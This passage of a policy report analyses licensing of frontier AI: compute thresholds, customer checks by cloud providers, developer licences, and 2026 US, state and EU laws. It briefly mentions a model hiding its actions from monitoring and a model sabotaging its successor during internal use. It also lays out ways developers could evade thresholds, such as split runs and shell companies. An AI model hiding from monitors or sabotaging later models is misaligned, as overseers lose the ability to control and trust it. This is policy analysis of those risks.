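| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 12,000,000 TPP | 760 | 39 days | 1.1 years |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days |

These times depend heavily on the assumptions. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve them. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50 per cent of full speed, so in their estimate 16 H100s need only two years for 10²⁴ FLOP and 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP.

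#### Why the hardware limit has to be low

The hardware limit has to be low enough that an illegal training run on a site below it would take longer than anyone is willing to wait, because such a site can run for as long as its owner likes. Suppose a law requires a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who wants to finish in 90 days needs about 3,250 H100s. If the hardware limit were set at that number, an owner with half as many chips could do the same run in six months without supervision.

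The proposals differ a lot in how long a site at the hardware limit would take to reach the matching training limit. It would take nearly eight years at either of Miotti and colleagues' hardware limits, but about 290 days at either of Aguirre's, and a patient developer might well accept that wait.

A lower limit covers more sites, and small sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly because few individuals own that many and partly because a lower limit would be harder to enforce.

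### Why a fixed threshold ages

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the low estimate, the margin in a hardware limit soon disappears. The 100-chip site above would need nearly eight years to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP today, but after two years of threefold annual improvement it could train an equally capable one in under eleven months. At the high estimate, a single year of progress would cut the time to about seven weeks.

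Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. If a regulator lowered the threshold on a fixed schedule, another jump of that size would leave it too high.

Limits on computing power might themselves slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Scher and colleagues don't rely on this effect. They would also restrict the research itself, which is far more intrusive than licensing.

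#### Building on existing models

A developer can also start from a model that someone else has trained, either by fine-tuning it or by using distillation to train a smaller one. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If the original training took 10²⁶ FLOP, fine-tuning might take less than 10²⁴, well below the EU's threshold.

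A regulator could add the original training to the newcomer's total, but then a hobbyist making a trivial change to a large open-weight model would need a licence. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' treaty avoids this by counting only the new training. Distillation is harder to regulate because the new model may share no weights with the old one. The amount of compute saved also varies, so no single correction to the threshold would work.

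#### Computing at the time of use

Many models now give better answers when they have more computing power to work through a question, which is a problem for thresholds based on training compute. In an example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training, but a developer might get it from a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP by having the model reason for longer or try many answers. That hundredfold reduction is hypothetical. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite an OpenAI researcher who compared the gain from reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in algorithms, though such a gain presumably applies only to tasks that benefit from long reasoning.

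Ansari found that the EU's law, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code all set thresholds for training but none for use. Hardware limits partly fill this gap because, as Barnett points out, if a model needs enormous computing power to become dangerous, its user may need a large cluster that regulators already monitor.

#### Training across several sites

A developer could also spread a training run over many sites, each below the hardware limit. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, one cluster of 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such clusters, costing about $50 million at 2025 prices, would take about a week if they could share the work perfectly. Exchanging data over slow connections would delay them, but even with large delays they could finish within months.

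Lawyers can deal with part of this by defining a cluster broadly. Scher and colleagues count separate groups of chips as one cluster if fast links join them or if they work together on a job. The US rule also adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", according to Morrison Foerster. These definitions make the evasion illegal, but a regulator still has to detect it. Barnett suggests also limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would restrict the size of the model each site could handle. If that failed, governments could lower the limit on speed, but they would then have to monitor many more owners.

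### Changing the number

A threshold written into a statute may take years to change. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts meet regularly to revise it, and that regulators have the power to act quickly on their advice. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's compute threshold and add new benchmarks through a delegated act, without full approval from Parliament. ControlAI would give the job of revising the threshold to a board of experts within the US regulator.

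Scher and colleagues would also let the head of their treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This seems a sensible compromise, since officials could respond to a sudden discovery but could not keep a stricter rule indefinitely on their own authority.

Experts also need a way to choose the new threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving successive models the same broad set of tests. If a new model matches an older one's score with a third of the training compute, the regulator has evidence for cutting the threshold to a third. The testers would have to give both models the same computing power during the tests, or the newer one might match the score only because it used more. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a large safety margin, because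 the tests are still imprecise.

An automatic yearly cut would be more predictable for companies, but the threshold would soon become absurdly low. If Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s fell by two thirds each year, it would be below one H100 after three years, and the regulator would be monitoring individual chips.

#### The burden on small firms

Lowering a training threshold brings in smaller firms quickly. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 16-bit precision and 40 per cent of peak speed. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs $14 million. A run of 10²³ FLOP would cost only $140,000, which many start-ups and university laboratories could afford. For them, a licence application might cost more than the training. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that broad coverage would also distract regulators from the most serious risks.

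SB 1047 included a second condition to protect small developers, which was that the training must also cost more than $100 million. But as computing power gets cheaper, $100 million buys a larger run, so this condition would exempt steadily more capable models. A minimum level of company spending has a similar effect. Either condition would suit a law aimed only at the leading developers, but a law aimed at dangerous abilities would gradually stop covering models that have them.

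Toner and Fist describe two ways to combine criteria. A law could set a high compute threshold and use other criteria, such as test results, to cover particular models below it. Or it could cover many developers and let those with low-risk models claim an exemption. The high threshold is easier on small firms because they need to do nothing unless their model raises concern, whereas obtaining an exemption takes time and legal advice. But somebody has to test the smaller models. A regulator could test the most capable of these itself, at public expense, and require a licence only when the results justify it.

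## Licensing companies that supply computing power

A government could require compute providers, as a condition of their licence, to check and report on their large customers, much as banks do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers protect the models on their machines, keep records, check what customers tell them, and cut off customers who break the rules.

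### Two designs

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the rules banks follow for checking customers. A US provider would fully check any customer whose total use approaches a threshold. Egan and Heim suggest setting it at the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4, which outside estimates put at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers would have to make these checks but wouldn't need a licence to operate.

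ControlAI's compute licence depends on the size of the site. Any cloud company or data centre above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) would need a licence, and would have to track its hardware and check its customers.

| Case | Egan and Heim | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with 50,000 H100s | Monitors each customer's total use and fully checks those near the threshold | Needs a licence and must check customers |
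| Start-up renting 50 of those H100s for a month | No full check | Probably checked, since the plan gives no minimum |
| University with 150 H100s of its own | Not covered | Needs a licence |
| Developer training in its own data centre | Covered only if the government extends the scheme | Needs a licence |

ControlAI's licence would cover far more sites. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, enough power for a large training run in 2023. A site with 100 H100s draws only about an eighth of a megawatt. A low threshold for licensing sites is still needed to catch slow training runs, but the threshold for investigating customers can be much higher.

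### The conditions, in order

#### Registering the site

Before opening a site, the provider would tell the regulator where it is, who owns and runs it, which chips it holds and how they are linked. The provider would then report chips that arrive, leave or fail, and the regulator could compare these reports with the chip sellers' records. The 2023 US executive order had a simpler rule that required owners of clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, to report the clusters' existence and location. Heim and colleagues point out that smaller clusters could also train frontier models.

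Registration is also a good time to inspect security. Heim and colleagues think that a careful provider and customer can keep out most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not government-backed hackers. A regulator could therefore demand stronger protection at sites that hold the weights of frontier models.

#### Identifying customers and owners

Egan and Heim propose that a corporate customer supply proof of incorporation, its registered address, its directors, a tax number and a general description of what it wants the chips for. The provider would also identify everyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company or has substantial control over it, and check the answers against government registers. The control test is important because five partners with 20 per cent each would all fall below the ownership threshold.

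Forged documents are a growing problem because AI can produce convincing ones. Banks sometimes commission an intelligence report on the owners of their riskiest customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers could do the same, but this is realistic only if few customers need such a check.

#### Setting a reporting level and keeping records

The regulator sets the amount of computing power at which the provider must report a customer. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of their threshold, so that the provider can finish its checks in time. If a customer reaches the threshold without passing these checks, the provider cuts off access. Customers should rarely reach the threshold unexpectedly, because they usually negotiate orders this large with sales staff.

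The provider also records which chips each customer used, when and where. It already needs these records for billing, but the licence would specify how long it must keep them and in what form.

#### Reporting large or suspicious jobs

Providers would make some reports automatically, when a customer passed the reporting level, and would have to use judgement for others. Egan and Heim's warning signs include money from an unclear source, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. A provider should also ask questions if a customer said it would run a finished model but its usage looks like training.

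#### Suspending service

Providers can slow a job, stop it or close the account. But Heim and colleagues explain that providers can't yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A suspension order should therefore name an account or a group of chips.

Pausing a training run does limited damage, since developers regularly save copies of the model and can resume from the latest one. Cutting off a model that a hospital is using could do much more harm. An order to shut down a service in use should therefore require stronger evidence than an order to pause training, and in either case the customer needs a quick way to appeal.

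### What a provider can see

A provider knows from its billing records alone how many chips of each type it allocated and for how long, and customers can hardly falsify those figures. It also measures power use and the traffic between machines to keep the cluster running. Some providers take readings from individual chips, such as how busy the processor and memory are.

In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to be fairly recognisable, because tens of thousands of chips would work at a steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. They report that classifiers trained on records from an MIT computing cluster identified which of ten kinds of model design an AI job used with 95 per cent accuracy.

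A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time would still produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs a year, of which 20 are undeclared training runs. The classifier would catch 19 of them and wrongly flag 49 other jobs, so nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false. The provider would therefore have good reason to question a flagged customer, but little reason to cut off service because of the alarm alone.

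Real jobs may also be harder to classify than those in the studies, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Disguising training usually makes it less efficient, which is some deterrent when a run costs millions. Training has also changed since 2024. Developers now often have a model attempt problems and reward its good answers. While the model is producing those attempts, the job looks a lot like serving users.

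A provider normally can't see a customer's code, training data or model, so it can't tell whether the customer trained on virus genomes or ran a legally required safety test. Engineers are working on chips that could prove such facts without exposing the data, but a provider's licence shouldn't depend on these chips yet.

### A customer rents 2,000 H100s for 90 days

At 16 bits, each H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds. The largest possible training run is therefore:

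2,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 7,776,000 = 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result depends on the precision of the numbers and on how busy the chips are.

| Average speed | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent of full speed | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40 per cent of full speed | 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Suppose the reporting level is 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as ControlAI's threshold for a training licence. A provider accepting an order doesn't know how efficiently the customer will use the chips, so it should assume they will run at full 16-bit speed. If the order could reach 10²⁵ FLOP on that assumption, the provider should report it before the job starts. The report would give the customer, its owners, the chips, the dates and the stated purpose. If the customer plans a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider should also ask for the customer's training licence.

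If the provider counts the customer's use at full speed, the customer would reach 50 per cent of the level on day 30, 80 per cent on day 47 and 100 per cent on day 59. The provider can correct the figure afterwards from its measurements. If the customer had actually run at 40 per cent of full speed and 16-bit precision, it would have stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP and needed no training licence. Its final model would probably have used even less, because Egan and Heim estimate that developing a system can take two to four times the computing power of the training run itself.

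The regulator should publish a standard speed for each chip, because two honest providers could otherwise reach different answers about the same order. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 60,000 H100s running at 34 per cent of top speed, which implies a top speed of about 630 trillion operations a second per chip. If the top speed were 989 trillion, about 38,000 chips would be enough at the same 34 per cent.

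### The same order, divided among three providers

The customer could rent 667 H100s from each of three providers for 90 days. Each provider would calculate a maximum of 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the reporting level, so none would report anything. The customer would have to link the three sites over slow connections, which would delay training.

It could avoid the delay by renting all 2,000 chips from one provider for 30 days, saving the model, and continuing with the next provider. Each provider would again supply only 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to monitor a customer's computing speed as well as its total computation. For example, a regulator could require a report on any customer with enough chips to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days (about 1,300 H100s).

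| Division of the order | Maximum at each provider | Caught by a limit on total use? | Caught by a limit of 1,300 H100s? | Caught by pooled records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 667 chips at each for 90 days | 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No | Yes |
| 2,000 chips at each for 30 days | 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | Yes | Yes |

To pool the records, providers could tell the regulator about every customer that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the reporting level. That is about 281,000 H100-hours, which would cost $560,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, so most small customers would stay out of the database. The regulator would add the three entries and get 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the reporting level.

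Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold makes it impractical to split a training run between providers. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computing power as the last, so if the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the next one. This is a good argument for large jumps, but the customer here is only 50 per cent over the threshold and could hide the run by using two providers.

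Pooling works only if the regulator can tell that the three customers are the same developer. A developer could order through three shell companies with different directors, so the records need to name the companies' owners. Unusual traffic between the providers' sites would be another clue.

Providers could also compare their customer lists directly. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the names that appear on both lists without revealing the others. But US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other, so Egan and Heim want official guidance first. Sending the records to the regulator seems simpler, and the regulator can then look for similar names and shared addresses as well as exact matches.

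### The US proposal of January 2024

The United States came close to requiring identity checks for cloud customers. In January 2021, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write rules for checking the identities of foreign customers. The aim was to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers, attacking from them and quickly moving to new ones. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 also called for rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

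BIS published the draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. It would have required providers to collect every new customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. Providers would have had to verify only foreign customers and foreign owners, using the same 25 per cent and control tests as Egan and Heim, and to keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account.

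American providers would also have had to make foreign resellers run the same checks, and drop any reseller that failed to do so within 30 days. If a foreign customer might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report the customer and the training run. The Commerce Secretary could have restricted accounts linked to foreign hackers, or to a country that many such hackers used. Heim and colleagues note that this would have given officials no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later.

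The rule covered almost any service on which customers could run their own software, including free trials, whether or not the software involved AI. BIS estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher number included all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably didn't sell cloud services.

The industry group i2Coalition (2024) objected that providers would have to collect data on all their American customers to find the foreign ones. This was largely correct, since the draft required basic details from every customer. The group also complained that companies faced large fines without a safe harbour, a set of steps that would protect them from punishment if followed. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Washington think tank ITIF supported the aim but expected the measures to be ineffective.

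The proposal appears to be dormant. An unofficial Federal Register tracker showed no final rule in February 2026. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI-training reports and the reseller checks. The 2021 order survived, and Trump (2025) still listed it among the measures in effect when he extended the underlying national emergency for another year that March. BIS could therefore revive the basic identity checks as long as presidents keep renewing the emergency. The November 2026 export rule on remote access is much narrower than the 2024 proposal.

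### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Customer checks can become expensive, as they have in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Compute providers would spend far less if they investigated only their largest customers. At $2 per chip-hour, the order for 2,000 H100s is worth $8.6 million, so even a $50,000 investigation would add only 0.6 per cent to its cost.

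Small providers would have more difficulty because they need staff and software for the checks even if they have only two or three large customers. A licence could therefore push business towards Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Free software and a standard reporting form from the regulator would help.

Usage records can reveal trade secrets even though they contain no code or training data. A rival that sees a sudden order for 50,000 chips can infer that a developer is probably preparing a large model, and the biggest cloud companies build models that compete with their customers'. This is another reason to send records to the regulator and not to other providers. Officials would have to protect the database well, since foreign spies would also want access to it.

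Personal data needs protection too. European judges have struck down two agreements that let companies move personal data to the United States, and a rule requiring providers to report European customers to the US government could well be challenged in the same courts. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report such customers to their own government, which would share some of the information with the United States.

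### Developers that own their data centres

A developer that trains models on its own chips has no outside customer to identify and little reason to report itself. Close partners can have the same problem, because a cloud company that profits from a developer's success may not want to interrupt its training. Heim and colleagues give Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic as examples.

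An exemption for these companies would leave out some of the largest training runs and give other developers a reason to buy chips instead of renting them. ControlAI's licence avoids this because it applies to data centres regardless of who uses them. Egan and Heim would consider extending their scheme to in-house computing, but expect this to need additional legal authority.

The regulator would have to rely less on the company's word. It could require usage records directly from the data centre, have a senior executive sign them, and inspect without notice. It could also use electricity bills as a rough check on reported usage. Two thousand busy H100s draw about 2.5 megawatts before cooling, so the regulator could question a company that used that much power but reported the chips as idle. Heim and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers and, in the longer term, requiring more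 independence between providers and the developers they supply.

### Penalties for providers

Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985, regulators almost never enforced the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements, and few American banks complied. Reporting rose sharply across the industry after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

A fine of that size would mean little to a large cloud company. Suppose a provider makes a 20 per cent profit on the $8.6 million order, or about $1.7 million, and expects the regulator to catch one violation in ten. The fine would have to exceed $17 million to make violations unprofitable on average. Better detection would allow smaller fines, so Egan and Heim suggest paying employees who report violations.

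Under the 2024 proposal, mistakes would usually lead to civil penalties, while deliberate violations could be crimes. A licensing law should make the same distinction, and should protect a provider that carried out the required checks but was deceived by a good forgery. Otherwise providers may refuse legitimate foreign customers or send the regulator thousands of pointless reports.

Withdrawing the licence of a major provider would also cut off thousands of innocent customers, so the threat is not very believable. A ban on accepting new orders above the reporting level would be easier to use. The provider would lose its most valuable AI business until it fixed the problem, while its existing customers could keep using its services.

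## Licensing companies that develop AI models

A compute provider can check that a customer has a training licence, but a regulator first has to decide who should get one. ControlAI proposes requiring a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge suggests gradually turning companies' duties to notify the government into a requirement to get its permission. Only one of the main US federal bills of 2026 would require government permission.

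### From application to release

The table shows how a licence combining the two proposals might work for a developer that wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither proposal describes every stage, so some entries, especially those on internal use, are additions to fill the gaps.

| Stage | Evidence from the developer | Who judges it | Grounds for refusal | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
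| Notice before training | Owners, site, dates and planned FLOP | Regulator | False or missing information | Compute provider may not start the job |
| Risk plan | Expected abilities, security, planned tests and shutdown procedures | Regulator, advised by outside assessors | The plan fails to show that the risk is low enough | Training may not begin |
| Training | Usage reports and test results at agreed points | Data-centre auditors and independent testers | More computing power or greater abilities than the plan covers | Pause the run |
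| Internal use | Who has access, what the model may do and how staff monitor it | Regulator, advised by outside assessors | Safeguards too weak for the model's abilities | Restrict or end internal use |
| Release | Independent tests of the model and its safeguards | Regulator | The tests fail to show acceptable safety | Block the release |
| After release | Incident reports and new tests after large changes | Regulator | New evidence undermines the original approval | Suspend the model or withdraw the licence |

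#### Before and during training

The main document in the application is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the training run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to write one. Belfield proposes having outside assessors comment on the safety case at first, and later letting the regulator refuse permission for the run, as regulators can for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

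Belfield expects this to add little work, because companies plan and check such large runs anyway. Waiting for an answer could cost more than writing the application. The developer would need about 163,000 H100s to finish in 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, those chips would cost $7.8 million a day, so a month's delay with them idle would cost over $230 million. The developer would presumably apply early or use the chips for other work, but the regulator should still have a deadline.

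The regulator should also check security before training starts. Belfield uses the research institute RAND's security scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5. In 2024 no AI company had reached SL3, the level likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. To reach the top levels, which are meant to keep out foreign governments, companies would probably need help from their own country's intelligence agencies.

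ControlAI would also ban outright any model that surpassed human intelligence in general tasks, or that improved or developed other AI systems. The second ban would be very difficult to apply now. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in research. A regulator who read the ban literally would probably have to refuse a license to every leading developer. A more practical condition would limit what AI systems can change in the next model without a person's approval.

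During training, the regulator could require tests each time the total computation doubles, for example at 10²⁶, 2 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Testers could examine a saved copy of the model while training continued. The regulator would need to pause the run only if the model showed abilities that the approved plan had not allowed for.

#### Approving a release

Independent testers, such as a government's AI security institute, would examine the finished model and its safeguards. They would need more access than an ordinary customer has, possibly including the model's weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal that would have made developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. A compulsory test works as a licence only if officials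 can block a release based on the result.

ControlAI would put licensing under a commission whose members serve staggered terms, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. The board of experts that sets the thresholds could also order a shutdown. These arrangements would make it harder for one official to favour a friendly company than if a cabinet secretary decided alone. But ControlAI would also consider funding the regulator through fees. Only about six companies would pay them, so losing one could noticeably reduce the regulator's budget.

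### The bills and laws of 2026

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) are bills in the U.S. House of Representatives. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a third federal proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. Anthropic has also shown lawmakers a draft bill, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relies on Politico's reporting.

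| Text | Status | Main duties | Must developers get permission before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 and sent to two House committees | Register, publish a safety framework, accept audits | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Keep the ability to shut models down, report incidents | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | Introduced 23 September 2026 | Stop advanced work, then obtain a charter | Yes, once the pause ends |
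| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced when Politico reported on it in October 2026 | Accept regular assessments by registered evaluators | No |
| California and New York laws | Enacted | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | No |
| Illinois law | Enacted | The same, plus outside audits | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | No |

#### The FRONTIER Act

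The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it files a statement of its owners, offices and contacts and pays a fee. This is registration rather than licensing, because the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete statement. The lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists four more sponsors from both parties.

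Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), and each of the largest developers would have to hire one to inspect it. The IVO would report at least every six months. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations, though officials might be able to require this by regulation.

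IVOs would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could permit a lot of risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion but had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass. The people harmed might also not be the ones who benefit.

A June draft of the bill relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over releases, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The July bill adds emergency orders, with which the Commerce Secretary could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

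A provisional order could take effect before the Secretary had made a full finding. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would expire after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order lasting 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

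Courts could not review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this bill a similar order could end without a court examining the evidence. But the bill would stop any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as use by foreign military intelligence, might still be able to restrict a model under other laws.

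The bill would also block state laws on AI transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. As written, the bill would apparently block these laws immediately but give developers a year to publish their federal safety frameworks and arrange their first audits. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

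#### The Kill Switch Act and the proposed ban

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representative Ted Lieu, would require developers to be able to cut off users and shut down their models, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A model hiding its actions from a monitoring system would count as an incident, so the department could act before any deaths or damage occurred.

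A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The bill covers only companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new company could therefore release a very capable model and not be covered until the following year, unless officials changed the definition.

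The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. This charter is the only licence for developers in these bills.

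A charter might not be available to anyone, because the bill would also ban any system with even one "precursor" to superintelligence, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason points out that the bill's sponsors believe today's models can do this. The ban covers building, possessing and funding such systems. If officials applied it strictly, the leading developers would have to remove these abilities before they could qualify for a charter, and nobody knows how to do that reliably without damaging the rest of the model.

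#### Anthropic's draft

Tech Times UK describes a draft with almost the same harm thresholds as the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Requiring a judge's approval protects against political abuse better than the FRONTIER Act does. However, an evaluator who notices a danger early in a long assessment should not have to wait until the end to report it.

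The draft also gives the government less power than Anthropic supported in June. The company's policy framework would have let officials block or reverse releases that failed safety tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A model could fail a test without posing an imminent danger to more than 50 people. OpenAI's proposal from the same month included an evaluator who could not block a release.

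#### State laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has so far only told officials to study whether independent verification would work.

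CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that followed existing industry practice became law. The state laws may therefore change little at the most careful companies. They are still useful because a developer that has published a safety framework can't quietly abandon it when a rival gets ahead. AEI favors starting with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

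#### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties go further than disclosure because the developer must reduce the risks as well as describe them. The developer doesn't need approval to release the model, but the Commission can require it to restrict or withdraw the model afterwards.

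Britain has no equivalent law. The British version of ControlAI's plan would turn the government's AI Security Institute, which currently tests models and advises ministers, into an independent regulator. Applicants for a training licence would submit risk plans that matched the promises companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where they agreed to restrict development if the risks became unacceptable. The regulator could refuse a licence to a company that had made these promises but couldn't explain how it would keep them.

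### Hard cases

#### Models for internal use

A licence that applies only at release would not cover a developer's internal use of its model. The model may write code for the company's own systems and help to train its successor, so a mistake or sabotage could spread into later models. The Kill Switch Act doesn't cover a model that the developer keeps entirely to itself, and the EU's rules for developers mostly concern models on the market.

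The FRONTIER Act handles internal use better. Large developers would normally send officials a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, and IVOs would examine internal use at the largest ones. But a developer could start using a new model the day after sending a summary and go almost three months without reporting it. A licence should require developers to get approval before giving a new model access to important systems. For example, a developer might first let a small team use the model on isolated computers, then ask for wider access once the team had tested the monitoring.

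#### Continuous training

Developers often keep training a model after they have released it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, releases it, and then adds 10²⁵ FLOP of training each week. Each addition is only 2 per cent of the original amount, but after a year the total has roughly doubled. If the licence required a new review only when a single update exceeded 10 per cent, the developer would never need one.

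The regulator should add up all training since the last approval. With a 10 per cent limit, the developer would need a new review every five weeks, which is probably too often for a full application but reasonable for a standard set of tests. A small amount of training can add a dangerous ability, so a sharp rise in test scores should also trigger a review.

The FRONTIER Act counts later training towards its threshold, but gives officials 180 days to decide which changes are large enough to require a new report. It also lets them raise the threshold but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient.

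#### Open weights

None of the emergency powers in these bills would work well on an open-weight model. A FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but not anyone else who had already downloaded the weights. The Kill Switch Act requires an off switch that the developer of an open model cannot provide. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer releasing weights to publish a new report, but the developer could publish both on the same day, leaving no chance for anyone to object before the release.

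The regulator should test an open model without its safeguards, because users can remove them with a little further training. The testers should also try to improve the model's dangerous abilities, as a determined user would. Another sensible condition is a trial period, in which the developer offers the model on its own servers for several months and publishes the weights only if no serious problem appears. This would delay researchers who need the weights and would not reveal every later misuse, but the regulator would have evidence from real users before it decided whether to allow publication.

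#### Tests that cannot prove safety

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail. By a simple statistical rule, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of attempts, or 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. If users made a million similar attempts a day, up to 1,000 might succeed.

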